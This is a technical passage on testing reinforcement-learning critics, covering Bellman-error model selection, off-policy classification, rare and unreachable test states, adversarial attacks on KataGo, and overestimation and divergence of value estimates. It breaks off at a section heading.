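Testers who use fitted Q-evaluation also have to choose its settings, such as the network's design and the learning rate. Its training loss is a poor guide to these choices. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the loss tracked value error no better than Bellman error did. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because testers who use fitted Q-evaluation to tune a controller need something else to tune fitted Q-evaluation. In their preliminary tests, fitted Q-evaluation often diverged on controllers trained with conservative Q-learning, a common offline method.

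A tester might use one critic's estimates in place of true values when checking another critic. If both critics learned from the same log, however, they may agree about a side corridor that the log doesn't cover because they extrapolated to it in the same way.

### Removing the noise from Bellman error

MuJoCo's deterministic physics spared Fujimoto and colleagues a difficulty that arises whenever the environment is random. A log usually contains only one next step for each state and action, so testers can compute TD errors but not the expectation inside the Bellman error. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the consequence of squaring them:

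average squared TD error = average squared Bellman error + average variance of the target

The variance term depends on the critic's own predictions and can favour the wrong critic. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a door that is open half the time, with γ = 1. If the door is open, the robot delivers the parcel on the next step, and otherwise it fails. The correct values are 0.5 before the robot sees the door, 1 if it then sees that the door is open and 0 if it sees that the door is shut. A critic with these values has a squared TD error of 0.25 on the first step and 0 on the second. A critic that predicts 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has a squared TD error of 0.0625 on both steps. Its total is half that of the correct critic because it understates the difference in value between an open door and a shut one.

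An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error generally requires two independent next steps from the same state and action, which would mean resetting the environment. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) defends Bellman error and introduces *supervised Bellman validation*, which uses regression instead. The method sets aside 20% of the recorded runs and, for each candidate critic, trains a regression model on the rest to predict the critic's target from the state and action. This averages over the noise in individual next steps. The score is the gap between the critic and the predicted target on the runs set aside. Testers can tune the regression model offline because its targets, unlike true values, can be computed from the log. But van der Laan and colleagues note that every candidate needs its own regression, which adds computation and another source of error.

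Liu and colleagues avoid regression with a method called LSTD-Tournament, which multiplies each TD error by a weight that depends on the state and action, then averages the products. For the true value function, this average is zero in expectation for any choice of weights, because the errors are not squared and so noise above and below the target cancels. The method tests each candidate value function using every candidate in turn as the weights, and selects the one whose largest average is smallest.

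In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues proposed using the differences between candidates as the weights. If the true value function is among the candidates, its difference from any other candidate is that candidate's value error. Weighting by value error distinguishes the two critics in the earlier example. The one that is 100 too high everywhere scores 100 × 1 = 100, while the one with random errors of ±1 scores 1. When no candidate is exactly right, a penalty limits how much a poor comparison can inflate a score.

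Their guarantee requires this weighted average to be at least a fixed fraction κ of the average squared value error. The condition holds with κ = 1 − γ when the log comes from the tested controller itself, but it can fail under distribution shift. Even when it holds, the bound on the selected candidate's error includes the best candidate's Bellman error multiplied by 2/κ, which is 200 when κ = 1 − γ and γ = 0.99. Another version of the method drops the condition but has to estimate the ratio between how often the tested controller visits each state and how often that state appears in the log, which is undefined for states missing from the log.

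The researchers compared the methods on a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from the Hopper task. Its candidate value functions come from running controllers in simulators with altered gravity or noise, so the true returns are available for scoring. In 60 main settings, selecting by squared TD error gave an average error of 6.75 in the estimated return, compared with 2.46 and 3.09 for the two forms of LSTD-Tournament and 1.78 for the new method. In another 60 settings, where the log covered the tested controller's behaviour poorly, selecting by squared TD error gave an error of 12.02, compared with 5.26 for the new method.

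These results are good evidence that the repairs improve on squared TD error, but not that the selected value functions are accurate. On a larger benchmark, with 220 combinations of task, log and controller, the new method's average error was 0.599 of the range between the best and worst controllers' returns, compared with 0.587 for LSTD-Tournament and 0.733 for squared TD error. An error of more than half the range would often be too large to tell a good controller from a bad one.

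Both teams also scored the methods on returns from the start of an episode, so a value function could score well and still be wrong in a rare state. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that one form of LSTD-Tournament can perform poorly when the candidates differ mainly in rare states that the validation data missed. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues mixed data from the tested controller with data from a very different one, and most selection methods got worse as the tested controller's share of the data fell.

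*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) combines the usual one-step Bellman error with a two-step version. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible ratio of value error to Bellman error is 100 with one step and about 50 with two. The gain is smaller than it appears, because a constant value error of 100 produces a two-step Bellman error of 1.99 instead of 1, so the bound on the value error is still about 100. Looking further ahead also requires products of importance weights, which add noise. Biswas and colleagues accept that small residuals need not imply small value errors unless the test functions are rich enough to detect the mistakes.

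### Off-policy classification

Irpan and colleagues test whether a critic gives higher values to actions that can lead to success, rather than whether its predicted values are accurate. Their method, off-policy classification, applies to tasks that end in success or failure, with no other reward and γ = 1. They call an action feasible if the best possible controller could still succeed after taking it, and catastrophic otherwise. Every action in a successful run is feasible. A failed run may contain both kinds, so its actions stay unlabelled unless they also appear in a successful run.

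The score uses a threshold b:

OPC = share of actions from successful runs with Q above b − share of all recorded actions with Q above b

If a critic rates 90% of the actions from successful runs and 60% of all recorded actions above the threshold b, its score is the difference, 0.30. The tester chooses b separately for each critic to maximize its score, so adding 100 to every prediction doesn't change the score. A variant called SoftOPC replaces the two percentages with average Q-values.

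The theory behind the score gives a lower bound on the controller's success rate:

success rate ≥ 1 − T(e + c)

The lower bound on the success rate is 1 − T(e + c), where T is the number of steps, e is the average chance per step that the controller makes its first catastrophic choice, and c is the largest chance that bad luck turns a feasible action into a hopeless situation. For a fifty-step task with e = 0.01 and c = 0, the bound is 0.5. With c = 0.02 it is negative and therefore uninformative. Estimating e from the log also uses the wrong distribution of states, because the old controller chose which states to visit. Irpan and colleagues assume that classification errors on the log correlate well with errors in the states that matter. They call this a strong assumption but consider it reasonable when the log is broad.

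Classification worked well in a test on real-world robotic grasping. The researchers scored 15 controllers using 4,000 recorded attempts, then measured each controller's actual success rate, which ranged from 17% to 91%. The rank correlation between score and success rate was 0.94 for SoftOPC and 0.87 for the thresholded version. For TD error it was 0.48, although it was negative in simulated grasping (−0.37 and −0.51). Classification did less well in games with more randomness. On a simple decision tree, SoftOPC's rank correlation fell from 0.51 with no randomness to 0.20 when the environment replaced 80% of the chosen actions with random ones.

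A good score is weak evidence of low value error. An action with a 20% chance of success is feasible, so robot B's prediction of 0.95 in the side corridor counts as a correct classification. If none of the recorded visits to the corridor ended in success, any critic that placed those actions above the threshold would score worse, even if the new controller could succeed there. In either case, if the corridor supplies 1% of the recorded actions, those actions change the share of all recorded actions above the threshold by at most 0.01.

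### Choosing checkpoints from logged data

Testers who have a log and many saved versions of a model, or checkpoints, can be misled if they try one offline measure after another until something predicts performance. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) show this in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, a study of world models, which are learned simulators that predict future observations and rewards. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards over 25 steps and carries out the first action of the best sequence. The planner therefore relies on predicted returns, but not on a trained value function.

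The world models learned the game LunarLander from 872 human-piloted episodes. Every training run produced 100 checkpoints, and the researchers tested each one on 20 landings. In some runs the planner's return rose and then fell sharply. They call this "collapse", a term that refers to task return and not to value estimates. Five of eight runs with identical code and different random seeds collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

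Earlier versions of the paper reported that collapse could be predicted from the share of the reward prediction's sensitivity that lies in directions future observations can reveal. This share had a correlation of −0.71 with return in the one run studied, but across further runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. The researchers then fixed a warning rule on 19 runs and applied it to 12 later ones. The rule caught two collapses, missed six and raised one false alarm, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

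They next screened 27 offline metrics, including validation loss and errors in predicted observations and rewards. Four summaries of each metric, such as its final value and its trend, gave 108 candidate predictors for 17 runs. With so many candidates and so few runs, some strong correlations will appear by luck. A permutation test measures how strong these chance correlations can be by shuffling the outcomes among the runs many times and recording the highest of the 108 correlations each time. The cut-offs lay between 0.755 and 0.882 across the versions of the test, and no candidate passed.

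The best candidate was the trend in the model's error at predicting total reward over 25 steps, which had a correlation of 0.82. On 12 new runs, its correlations with the two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09. The prediction error kept falling in 10 of these runs, including some where the landings got worse.

With only 17 runs, the screen could have missed a moderately useful predictor, and all the collapses came from one game. None of the 27 metrics was a Bellman error, so the study did not test the repaired checks described above. But Smolyanskiy and Shock's explanation would apply to other offline measures too. Their metrics evaluate the model on recorded states or on short predictions that start from them, while a collapse develops over hundreds of steps that the planner chooses. Rare events matter most here. A crash subtracts 100 points, and the model predicted about −80 once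 it had processed the observation of the crash, but only −7 to −10 when it had to predict the crash 25 steps ahead.

Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small number of real test runs, an approach that *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) develops for choosing among world models. Small tests are noisy, however. Returns in LunarLander had a standard deviation of roughly 80 to 120 points between episodes, so an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 18 to 27 points. Picking the checkpoint with the highest average therefore favours lucky ones. One controller, chosen as the best of 20 checkpoints, averaged 217 points on the episodes used to choose it and 190 on 100 new ones.

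## Rare, unseen and unreachable states as test cases

Twenty test deliveries reveal almost nothing about the side corridor, which the delivery robot enters once in a hundred. To measure a critic there, testers have to put the robot in the corridor deliberately, and places it never goes need other methods. An unfamiliar test case can be any of the following:

| Test case | Definition | Delivery-robot example |
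|---|---|---|
| Rare state | The controller reaches it from the usual starts, but seldom | The side corridor |
| Off-policy state | Another controller could reach it from the usual starts, but this one doesn't | A loading bay the robot never drives into |
| Unreachable state | No controller can reach it from the usual starts, though the environment's rules still apply there | A full battery on the top floor, when the only charger is in the basement |
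| Unseen action in a familiar state | The training data contain the state, but not this action in it | Turning left where every recorded robot went straight on |
| Changed dynamics | The same state and action now lead somewhere else | A corridor with new, slippery flooring |

Rollouts in the original environment can measure the true value in the first four rows. With changed dynamics, the rollouts must be run on the new floor. Unseen actions can also distort the targets during training, before any test.

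The last row depends partly on how the designer describes the state. A newly locked door is an unfamiliar state if the description lists which doors are locked, and a change in dynamics if it doesn't.

### Out of which distribution?

Researchers use "out of distribution" for all five cases, but the phrase has meaning only once they name the distribution. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) count a state-action pair as in distribution if the training data included it. Witty and colleagues instead use the states that the finished controller visits as the reference. A loading bay that the robot explored in its first week and then avoided is in distribution by the first definition and off-policy by the second.

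The difference matters to outside evaluators, who may have the controller and its environment but no record of its training. As Witty and colleagues point out, these evaluators can't tell whether an off-policy state is new to the controller. An unreachable state is certain to be new to it, provided training began from the usual starting states.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing controllers on new levels. A program generates the levels, and the researchers train on one set and test on another. No sequence of moves turns one level into another, so a test level is unreachable from the training levels, but it is also an ordinary product of the level generator. Both descriptions are correct, and a report on such a test has to state which one it uses.

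"Out-of-distribution accuracy" is ambiguous in another way, because it can mean either the controller's success in unfamiliar conditions or the accuracy of its value predictions there. Cobbe and colleagues measured success when they found that agents overfit to surprisingly large training sets. In the side corridor, robot A succeeds only 20% of the time, but its value predictions are accurate, with an error of 0.05. In a hopeless state every controller scores zero, so only their value predictions can distinguish them.

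Michael Littman, who worked on the Amidar study with Witty, argues in his slides *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms* for reporting both reward and prediction accuracy, because neither is enough without the other. The slides also compare predicted and actual returns on CoinRun. Errors were larger on test levels than on training levels, but this gap closed with enough training data. Large errors were associated with failure.

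Part of the link between a critic's error and task failure comes from how the error is calculated. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and a critic correctly predicts an average of 0.8 for a group of levels that look alike. Its error is −0.2 on each level the controller completes and +0.8 on each one it fails. Comparing average error on training levels with average error on test levels avoids this effect, because both averages include successes and failures.

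Sedlmeier and colleagues instead measure whether a detector can tell unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. In their ensemble versions, a network makes ten value predictions, and the variance among them is the measure of uncertainty. The detector flags a case when its uncertainty exceeds the training average by more than one standard deviation. If the training uncertainties were normally distributed, this rule would also flag about 16% of the training cases.

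The ensembles detected unfamiliar cases reliably, while a version based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. A robot could use such a detector to determine when to call for help. But the detector would not measure the value error, because all ten predictions can be 0.95 in a corridor where the true value is 0.2.

### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

Witty and colleagues set two conditions for good performance in a state, one on the value estimate and one on the controller:

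|predicted value − true value| < δ

best possible value − true value < β

Here δ and β are small tolerances. Three measures of performance apply these conditions to different sets of states. A controller has high *repetition* performance if it meets both conditions in every state it reaches with probability greater than some small α. For *interpolation*, it must meet them in every off-policy state, and for *extrapolation*, in every unreachable state. Interpolation and extrapolation also cover every available action, including those the controller would never choose.

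A robot can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose both tolerances are 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed on 25% of visits to the side corridor. Robots A and B succeed on 20%, so both meet the performance condition, but only A meets the prediction condition. If the best possible robot would instead succeed on 90% of visits, both A and B fail the performance condition, though A's predictions are still accurate.

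Whether a rare state counts as on-policy or off-policy depends on α. The side corridor has a probability of 0.01 per delivery, so it is on-policy at α = 0.001 and off-policy at α = 0.05. Witty and colleagues only require α to be close to zero, so anyone applying the framework to rare states has to choose a value and report it.

A small grid world illustrates why the researchers wanted the third test. The agent starts in a fixed square and moves right at every step, either straight or diagonally, so it can never reach the upper left corner. It stores a separate value for each square. With enough exploration, it could learn the value of every reachable square to any precision and pass the first two tests, even though it cannot apply what it learned in one square to another. Its stored value for the upper left corner would remain whatever it was before training.

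### Making test states for Amidar

In the video game Amidar, a player runs along the lines of a grid, earns reward for each line segment crossed for the first time, and dies on touching one of five enemies. Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game, called Intervenidar, whose contents they could edit. They trained a deep Q-network, which chooses the move with the highest predicted value, and produced off-policy states in three ways:

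- **Random detours.** The agent played normally for between 100 and 900 steps, then took 10 or 20 random actions before resuming.
- **Human starts.** Four people played 30 games each. The researchers picked 75 long sequences of play and took nine states from each for the agent to continue from.
- **Agent swaps.** A differently trained agent played the opening, and the tested agent took over in the middle of the game.

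Each method can fail to produce a useful test state. Random actions may kill the player before the test begins, or leave it in a state it often reaches anyway. Two agents with different networks may still play alike. People may play for novelty or entertainment instead of score, though this can be an advantage because they reach states that no reward-seeking agent visits.

For unreachable states, the researchers edited the game before play began. An edit changes one thing at a time, so a drop in performance has an identifiable cause, whereas a human start may differ from ordinary play in a dozen respects. An edit can also make the game harder, and then a lower score wouldn't show poor generalisation. The researchers therefore trained a benchmark agent on each edited version and compared its reward with the baseline agent's:

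| Edit to the game | Benchmark agent's reward, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill one to four line segments in advance | 77% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |

The original agent did worst with filled segments and random starts, where it mostly stood still and often died without crossing a single segment. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, although the edit left the level slightly closer to completion. The benchmark agents earned 77% and 90% of the baseline on these two edits, so the games remained playable. The 14% for removing enemies is hard to interpret. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the benchmark agent probably trained badly and is a poor basis for comparison on that edit.

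Witty and colleagues infer from the correlation between high value error and low reward that the agent's ability to choose good actions depends on its ability to estimate values. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they divided each value error by the reward in the same condition. A constant error of 5 would appear as 10% where the agent earned 50 and as 100% where it earned 5.

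Even without that division, if a critic's prediction stayed at its usual level while the agent stood still, its error would grow exactly as the return shrank, whether or not the bad prediction caused the bad play. Finding the cause would require correcting the predictions and checking whether the agent then moved.

The experiment shows that reward in the normal game is a poor guide to choosing a training method for unfamiliar states. Longer training raised reward in the normal game but slightly reduced it elsewhere. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions did better than the baseline everywhere, and it got almost twice as much reward on human starts and the edited games. Its advantage was not consistent when the researchers changed the game's dynamics by giving the enemies a new movement rule and retrained only the later layers of each network.

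### How many episodes a rare state needs

If a controller reaches a state in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, the chance that 100 test episodes all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A 95% chance of seeing the state at least once takes about 3,000 episodes. Estimating its value takes far more than one visit, and collecting 100 visits would take around 100,000 episodes.

Rare states can be common as a group. If there are a thousand of them, each with a 0.001 probability of appearing in an episode, an episode contains one on average. A hundred episodes would then include about a hundred rare states, nearly all different. That is enough to estimate the average error over the group but not the error in any particular state, so testers have to decide which states to group together.

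Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, tests a chosen number from each, and combines the results using the groups' real frequencies. Take 1,000 test deliveries. Ordinary testing would include about ten visits to the side corridor, which gives its 20% success rate a standard error of 13 percentage points. If the tester instead stages 500 deliveries with the hallway blocked and 500 with it clear, the standard error in the corridor falls to 1.8 points. The overall success rate is then:

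0.99 × (success rate with the hallway clear) + 0.01 × (success rate with the hallway blocked)

Its standard error rises slightly, from about 1.0 to 1.3 points, because fewer runs took place in ordinary conditions. The same runs can also measure value error in each group and, if there are enough runs, calibration.

Staging a rare case takes some care, because a robot that a technician carries into the corridor won't have used the charge it would have spent on a detour. Blocking the hallway so that the robot drives there itself preserves such details.

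Importance weighting achieves a similar result by changing how often rare states occur and weighting the episodes to correct for it. A simulator could block the hallway in half of all episodes instead of 1%. Each blocked episode then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each clear one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With success rates of 0.2 in blocked episodes and 0.9 in clear ones, the expected weighted success rate is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.98 × 0.9 = 0.893, the true overall rate.

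The weights stay manageable when a tester alters one condition. If the tester alters many, the weights multiply together and a few runs can then dominate the average, as in importance sampling over long runs. A hazard that the simulator leaves out gets no weight, however common it is in the building.

Both methods require a list of conditions and an estimate of how often each occurs. Testers who don't know what to list can instead train a second program to search for failures. This can find a mistake that random testing would miss for years. It doesn't measure how often failures occur, because the search moves towards conditions that cause them, and the share of attempts that produce a failure depends on how good the search is.

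### Go programs against adversarial opponents

Go is a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human. Its neural network's two main outputs are probabilities for the next move and a value, which is the predicted chance of winning. A tree search uses both to choose a move. KataGo learned by playing against itself and used the results of those games to train its value output.

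Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. After KataGo was given a rule against such passes, that adversary lost all 1,000 games.

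A second adversary exploits a more serious weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move and was already well beyond human strength. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Human amateurs nevertheless beat the adversary.

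During these games KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence, and the prediction often collapsed only one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The researchers scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A 99% prediction of a win has a cross-entropy of 0.01 if the player wins and 4.6 if the player loses. In games the adversary won, the cross-entropy stayed above its self-play level for most of the game.

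The size of the value error here depends on which opponent the prediction assumes. KataGo's value output predicts the result if KataGo played both sides. Early in a game, when the adversary has made many poor moves, a 99% forecast might be right for an opponent that would never find the capture. A tester can't tell from the lost games alone whether the error comes from this mismatch or from misjudging the position, but could find out by playing the same positions out with KataGo on both sides. Just before the capture, such a forecast is much more clearly wrong, since any competent opponent would take the ring.

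The likely cause is that ring positions were too rare in KataGo's training. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved* gives an estimate of far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. Once a few tenths of a percent of training games started from such positions, many of KataGo's predictions shifted dramatically within two months.

KataGo's developer explains this more fully in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, inner shape, the state of the stones they enclose and many other ways, so the number of distinct situations is enormous. Self-play explores ordinary fights well, but the network generalizes too little from them to rings.

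### How the defences fared

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training, which already included hand-made ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional design was to blame.

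| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | Wins by newly trained or retrained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Defended well against the original adversary | 65% (4,096), and 91% with a new trick (512) |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Not listed | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games | 42% (65,536), and 81% with another adversary (512) |
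| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But anyone who tested the defenders only on the attacks they had trained against would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

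Adversary training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defender. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did relatively badly against its defender, but the adversary from the final round beat those same defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a critic has no large errors, unless other searches with comparable resources have also failed.

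In the new trick in the table's first row, KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of superko, a rule against repeating earlier positions. The trick involved no ring. KataGo's developer found that the network's raw predictions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, although the rule decided the result. He attributes this to the network generalising too far, because the same shape is usually harmless.

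This suggests that we can efficiently test a critic by changing one feature so that the true value reverses, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the prediction changes. The test doesn't require an estimate of how often the position occurs.

The attacks also show why a failure rate found by search can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary play. The 97.3% figure applies to games against one adversary, while the ordinary rate depends on how many opponents know the strategy. That number can grow, since people can learn the strategy too. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

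In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Go professional with eight world titles, said in a live stream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless players, even after giving the program a nine-stone advantage. His remark, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), did not come from a controlled test and doesn't establish which versions remain vulnerable.

KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Better average play does not show whether the rings still work. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which differed in architecture from KataGo's earlier networks, and it also lost to the rings.

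### Keeping related positions out of the test

The Go defences held against familiar attacks but failed against variants that look much the same to a human. A useful held-out region must therefore contain whole families of related states, because holding out positions at random would leave similar positions in the training data.

*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) builds such a split for Go and for Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. It first groups positions that are rotations or reflections of one another, so that a turned copy of a training position can't end up in the test. One part of the test contains new examples of families that appeared in training, and the other contains shapes that appeared in no training or development family, such as broken rows of four, threats in the corner and positions with several threats at once. The paper never pools the results for the two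 parts, so good scores on familiar shapes can't hide failures on new ones.

The study scores moves against correct answers that a separate program derives from the rules of the game. Testers could apply the same split to critics, though they would still need rollouts. The best possible value of a position with an immediate win is known without rollouts, but the position's true value for a particular controller is lower if that controller sometimes misses the winning move. For robot video, the RoboValue benchmark includes shifts of robot and scene.

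### Do unreachable states matter?

Ignoring unreachable states is justified as long as the environment and its starting states stay fixed. If no controller can reach a state from the usual starts, errors there can't reduce any controller's return, and a critic that uses capacity on such states may have less left for states that matter.

However, fewer states are unreachable than it first appears. The rules of Go always allowed KataGo's rings, which were rare only because KataGo usually played against itself. A tester who dismissed them as irrelevant would have mistaken states that KataGo doesn't reach on its own for states that nothing could lead it to.

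Unusual positions may also matter to people who use a critic for something other than play. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* gives the example of a classical Go problem, number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*. As far as Jane Street knew, every earlier program had failed almost completely on it because of its strange shapes and precise fights. Strong players would hardly ever reach this position in a game, but someone who asks a program to analyse it still needs an accurate value.

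For unreachable states, the argument depends on the agent continuing to start from its usual states. The robot with a full battery on the top floor becomes an everyday case once someone installs a charger there or carries the robot upstairs after a repair. Witty and colleagues recommend choosing edits that reflect the variation testers expect in use. They exclude states for which the environment's rules are undefined, and would not expect an agent to cope with a screen of random pixels.

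Unreachable states are still useful as experiments. A game of Amidar never starts with a segment already filled, but filled segments appear soon after every game begins. An agent that had learned what a filled segment means should have handled one at the start. The tested agent failed, which is evidence that it had memorised a route and a reason to trust its values less in rare states that the tester couldn't stage.

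Value errors in unreachable states should be left out of any overall average. These states have a frequency of zero in the original environment, so any other weight would reflect the tester's own forecast of how the environment will change.

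## Overestimation, divergence and collapse of value estimates

A value error in one state can spread to others during training, because bootstrapping builds each prediction from another one. The predictions may settle at levels that are too high, grow without limit, or lose the differences between good states and bad ones. Each problem needs its own measure:

| Problem | What happens | How to measure it |
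|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Predictions exceed the true values | Average value error, from rollouts |
| Divergence | Predictions grow far beyond any return the task allows | Size of the predictions, compared with the largest possible return |
| Value collapse | Good and bad states get nearly the same prediction | Difference between the predictions for good and bad cases |
| Feature loss | The critic's internal features become redundant or inactive | Feature rank and share of dormant units |
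| Fall in task performance | The controller earns less than it used to | Return in test episodes |

Overestimation, divergence and collapse can each occur without the others. Robot B overestimates its chance of delivery from the side corridor, but its prediction stays at 0.95 and it delivers as many parcels as robot A.

Researchers use "collapse" for several of these problems. *AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses "value collapse" to mean divergence. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a model collapses when its predictions stop being finite numbers. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to a critic's internal features. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024), it means a fall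 in task performance, which other researchers define differently. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) uses it for features, for the variety of a controller's actions and for its success rate.

### The largest possible value

Suppose no reward in a task exceeds R. A controller that earned R at every step forever would have a return of:

R + γR + γ²R + … = R / (1 − γ)

If the largest possible reward per step is R and the discount factor is γ, no true value can exceed R/(1 − γ). For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, so a tester can tell without running any rollouts that a prediction above 100 is wrong. The smallest possible reward gives a lower limit in the same way. Tasks that end have tighter limits. With at most 50 steps, the largest possible value in this example is about 39.5. In parcel delivery, which gives a reward of 1 only once, it is 1.

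Some critics predict bonuses as well as rewards. Soft actor-critic, a common method for controlling simulated robots, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably. As Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, the bonus at each step is the entropy of the controller's choice of action, a measure of its randomness, multiplied by a coefficient. The value function predicts the sum of rewards and later bonuses. If the bonus can reach 0.5 per step, the limit rises from 100 to about 150. A tester who compares such a critic with returns that leave out the bonus may wrongly conclude that the critic overestimates.

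The bound detects only gross errors. Robot B's 0.95 passes, and in the first example a prediction of 99 would pass even if the controller's true value were 5.

### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Suppose a junction has ten turnings, each with a true value of 0, and the critic's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No turning is overestimated on average, but the highest of the ten predictions averages about 1.54 and is above zero 99.9% of the time.

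Q-learning uses this highest prediction as the value of the next state, so an unbiased set of errors produces a biased target. Duan and colleagues calculate what one small update does to a neural network. On average, it raises the prediction above what a correct target would have produced by approximately:

step size × γ × δ × (squared length of the prediction's gradient)

Here δ is the expected amount by which the highest prediction exceeds the highest true value. At the junction, δ is 1.54. If the critic stores each value separately, the gradient has length 1, so a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.99 give an upward push of 0.15.

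Repeated updates can turn this small upward bias into a large error. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, all rewards are 0 and the errors keep the same spread. If the average prediction is m, the average target is γ(m + 1.54), and they are equal when m = 1.54γ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, m is about 152. The predictions are far too high but stop rising, so this is overestimation without divergence.

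The bias is smaller when the actions differ more in value. If one turning were worth 5 and the others 0, the same errors would rarely change which prediction was highest, and the bias would nearly disappear.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the action with one critic and taking its value from another. If the two critics have independent errors, the expected estimate for the chosen turning is again 0. A later variant, used in soft actor-critic, takes the lower of two critics' predictions. Duan and colleagues warn that this can cause considerable underestimation. For example, if an action's true value is 0 and the two predictions have independent standard normal errors, the lower prediction averages −0.56.

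Neither remedy deals with actions that are missing from the data. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) distinguish bias caused by the maximum from errors in extrapolating to missing actions. They trained critics on smaller and smaller fractions of fixed datasets from nine Atari games, then ran the resulting controllers. Double Q-learning still overestimated severely, and did so more as the data shrank. A critic that learned the value of the recorded behaviour, without taking any maximum during training, overestimated far less. The two methods earned similar scores with the full datasets, but the second scored much better with little data.

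Their measure of overestimation averages the square of max(prediction − return, 0), so it ignores underestimates. When returns are random, it gives even a perfect critic a positive score, as squared error from single runs does. For a robot that succeeds half the time, that score is 0.125. This flaw can't explain differences of several orders of magnitude, but it makes the measure unsuitable for comparing small ones.

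### How an update can raise its own target

Divergence needs a feedback loop, and a critic with a single weight w is enough to produce one. Let the critic predict w in one state and 2w in the next, so the two states have features 1 and 2. The reward is 0, and so are both true values. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, an update at the first state proceeds as follows:

1. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w.
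2. The gap between the target and the prediction is 1.8w − w = 0.8w.
3. The update adds a tenth of the gap, so w becomes 1.08w.

The update raises the prediction by 0.08w but the target by 0.144w, so the gap it was meant to close grows by 8%. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. If w starts negative, it becomes more negative at the same rate, so a diverging critic can also underestimate. This is why researchers often track the absolute size of the predictions, |Q|.

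Computing the targets with a frozen copy of the critic delays the growth but does not prevent it. If the critic fits each frozen target completely before the copy is refreshed, w grows by a factor of 1.8 with each refresh.

Enough data from the second state would stop the growth. If the episode ends after that state with no reward, an update there has a target of 0 and changes w to w − 0.1 × 2w × 2 = 0.6w. One such update outweighs six updates at the first state (1.08⁶ × 0.6 = 0.95) but not seven (1.03). The same critic and learning rule can therefore converge or diverge depending on how often each state appears in the data. A controller that learns from its own complete episodes visits both states equally often, but an offline dataset may contain many steps into a state and few or none out of it.

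### Two tests for the feedback loop

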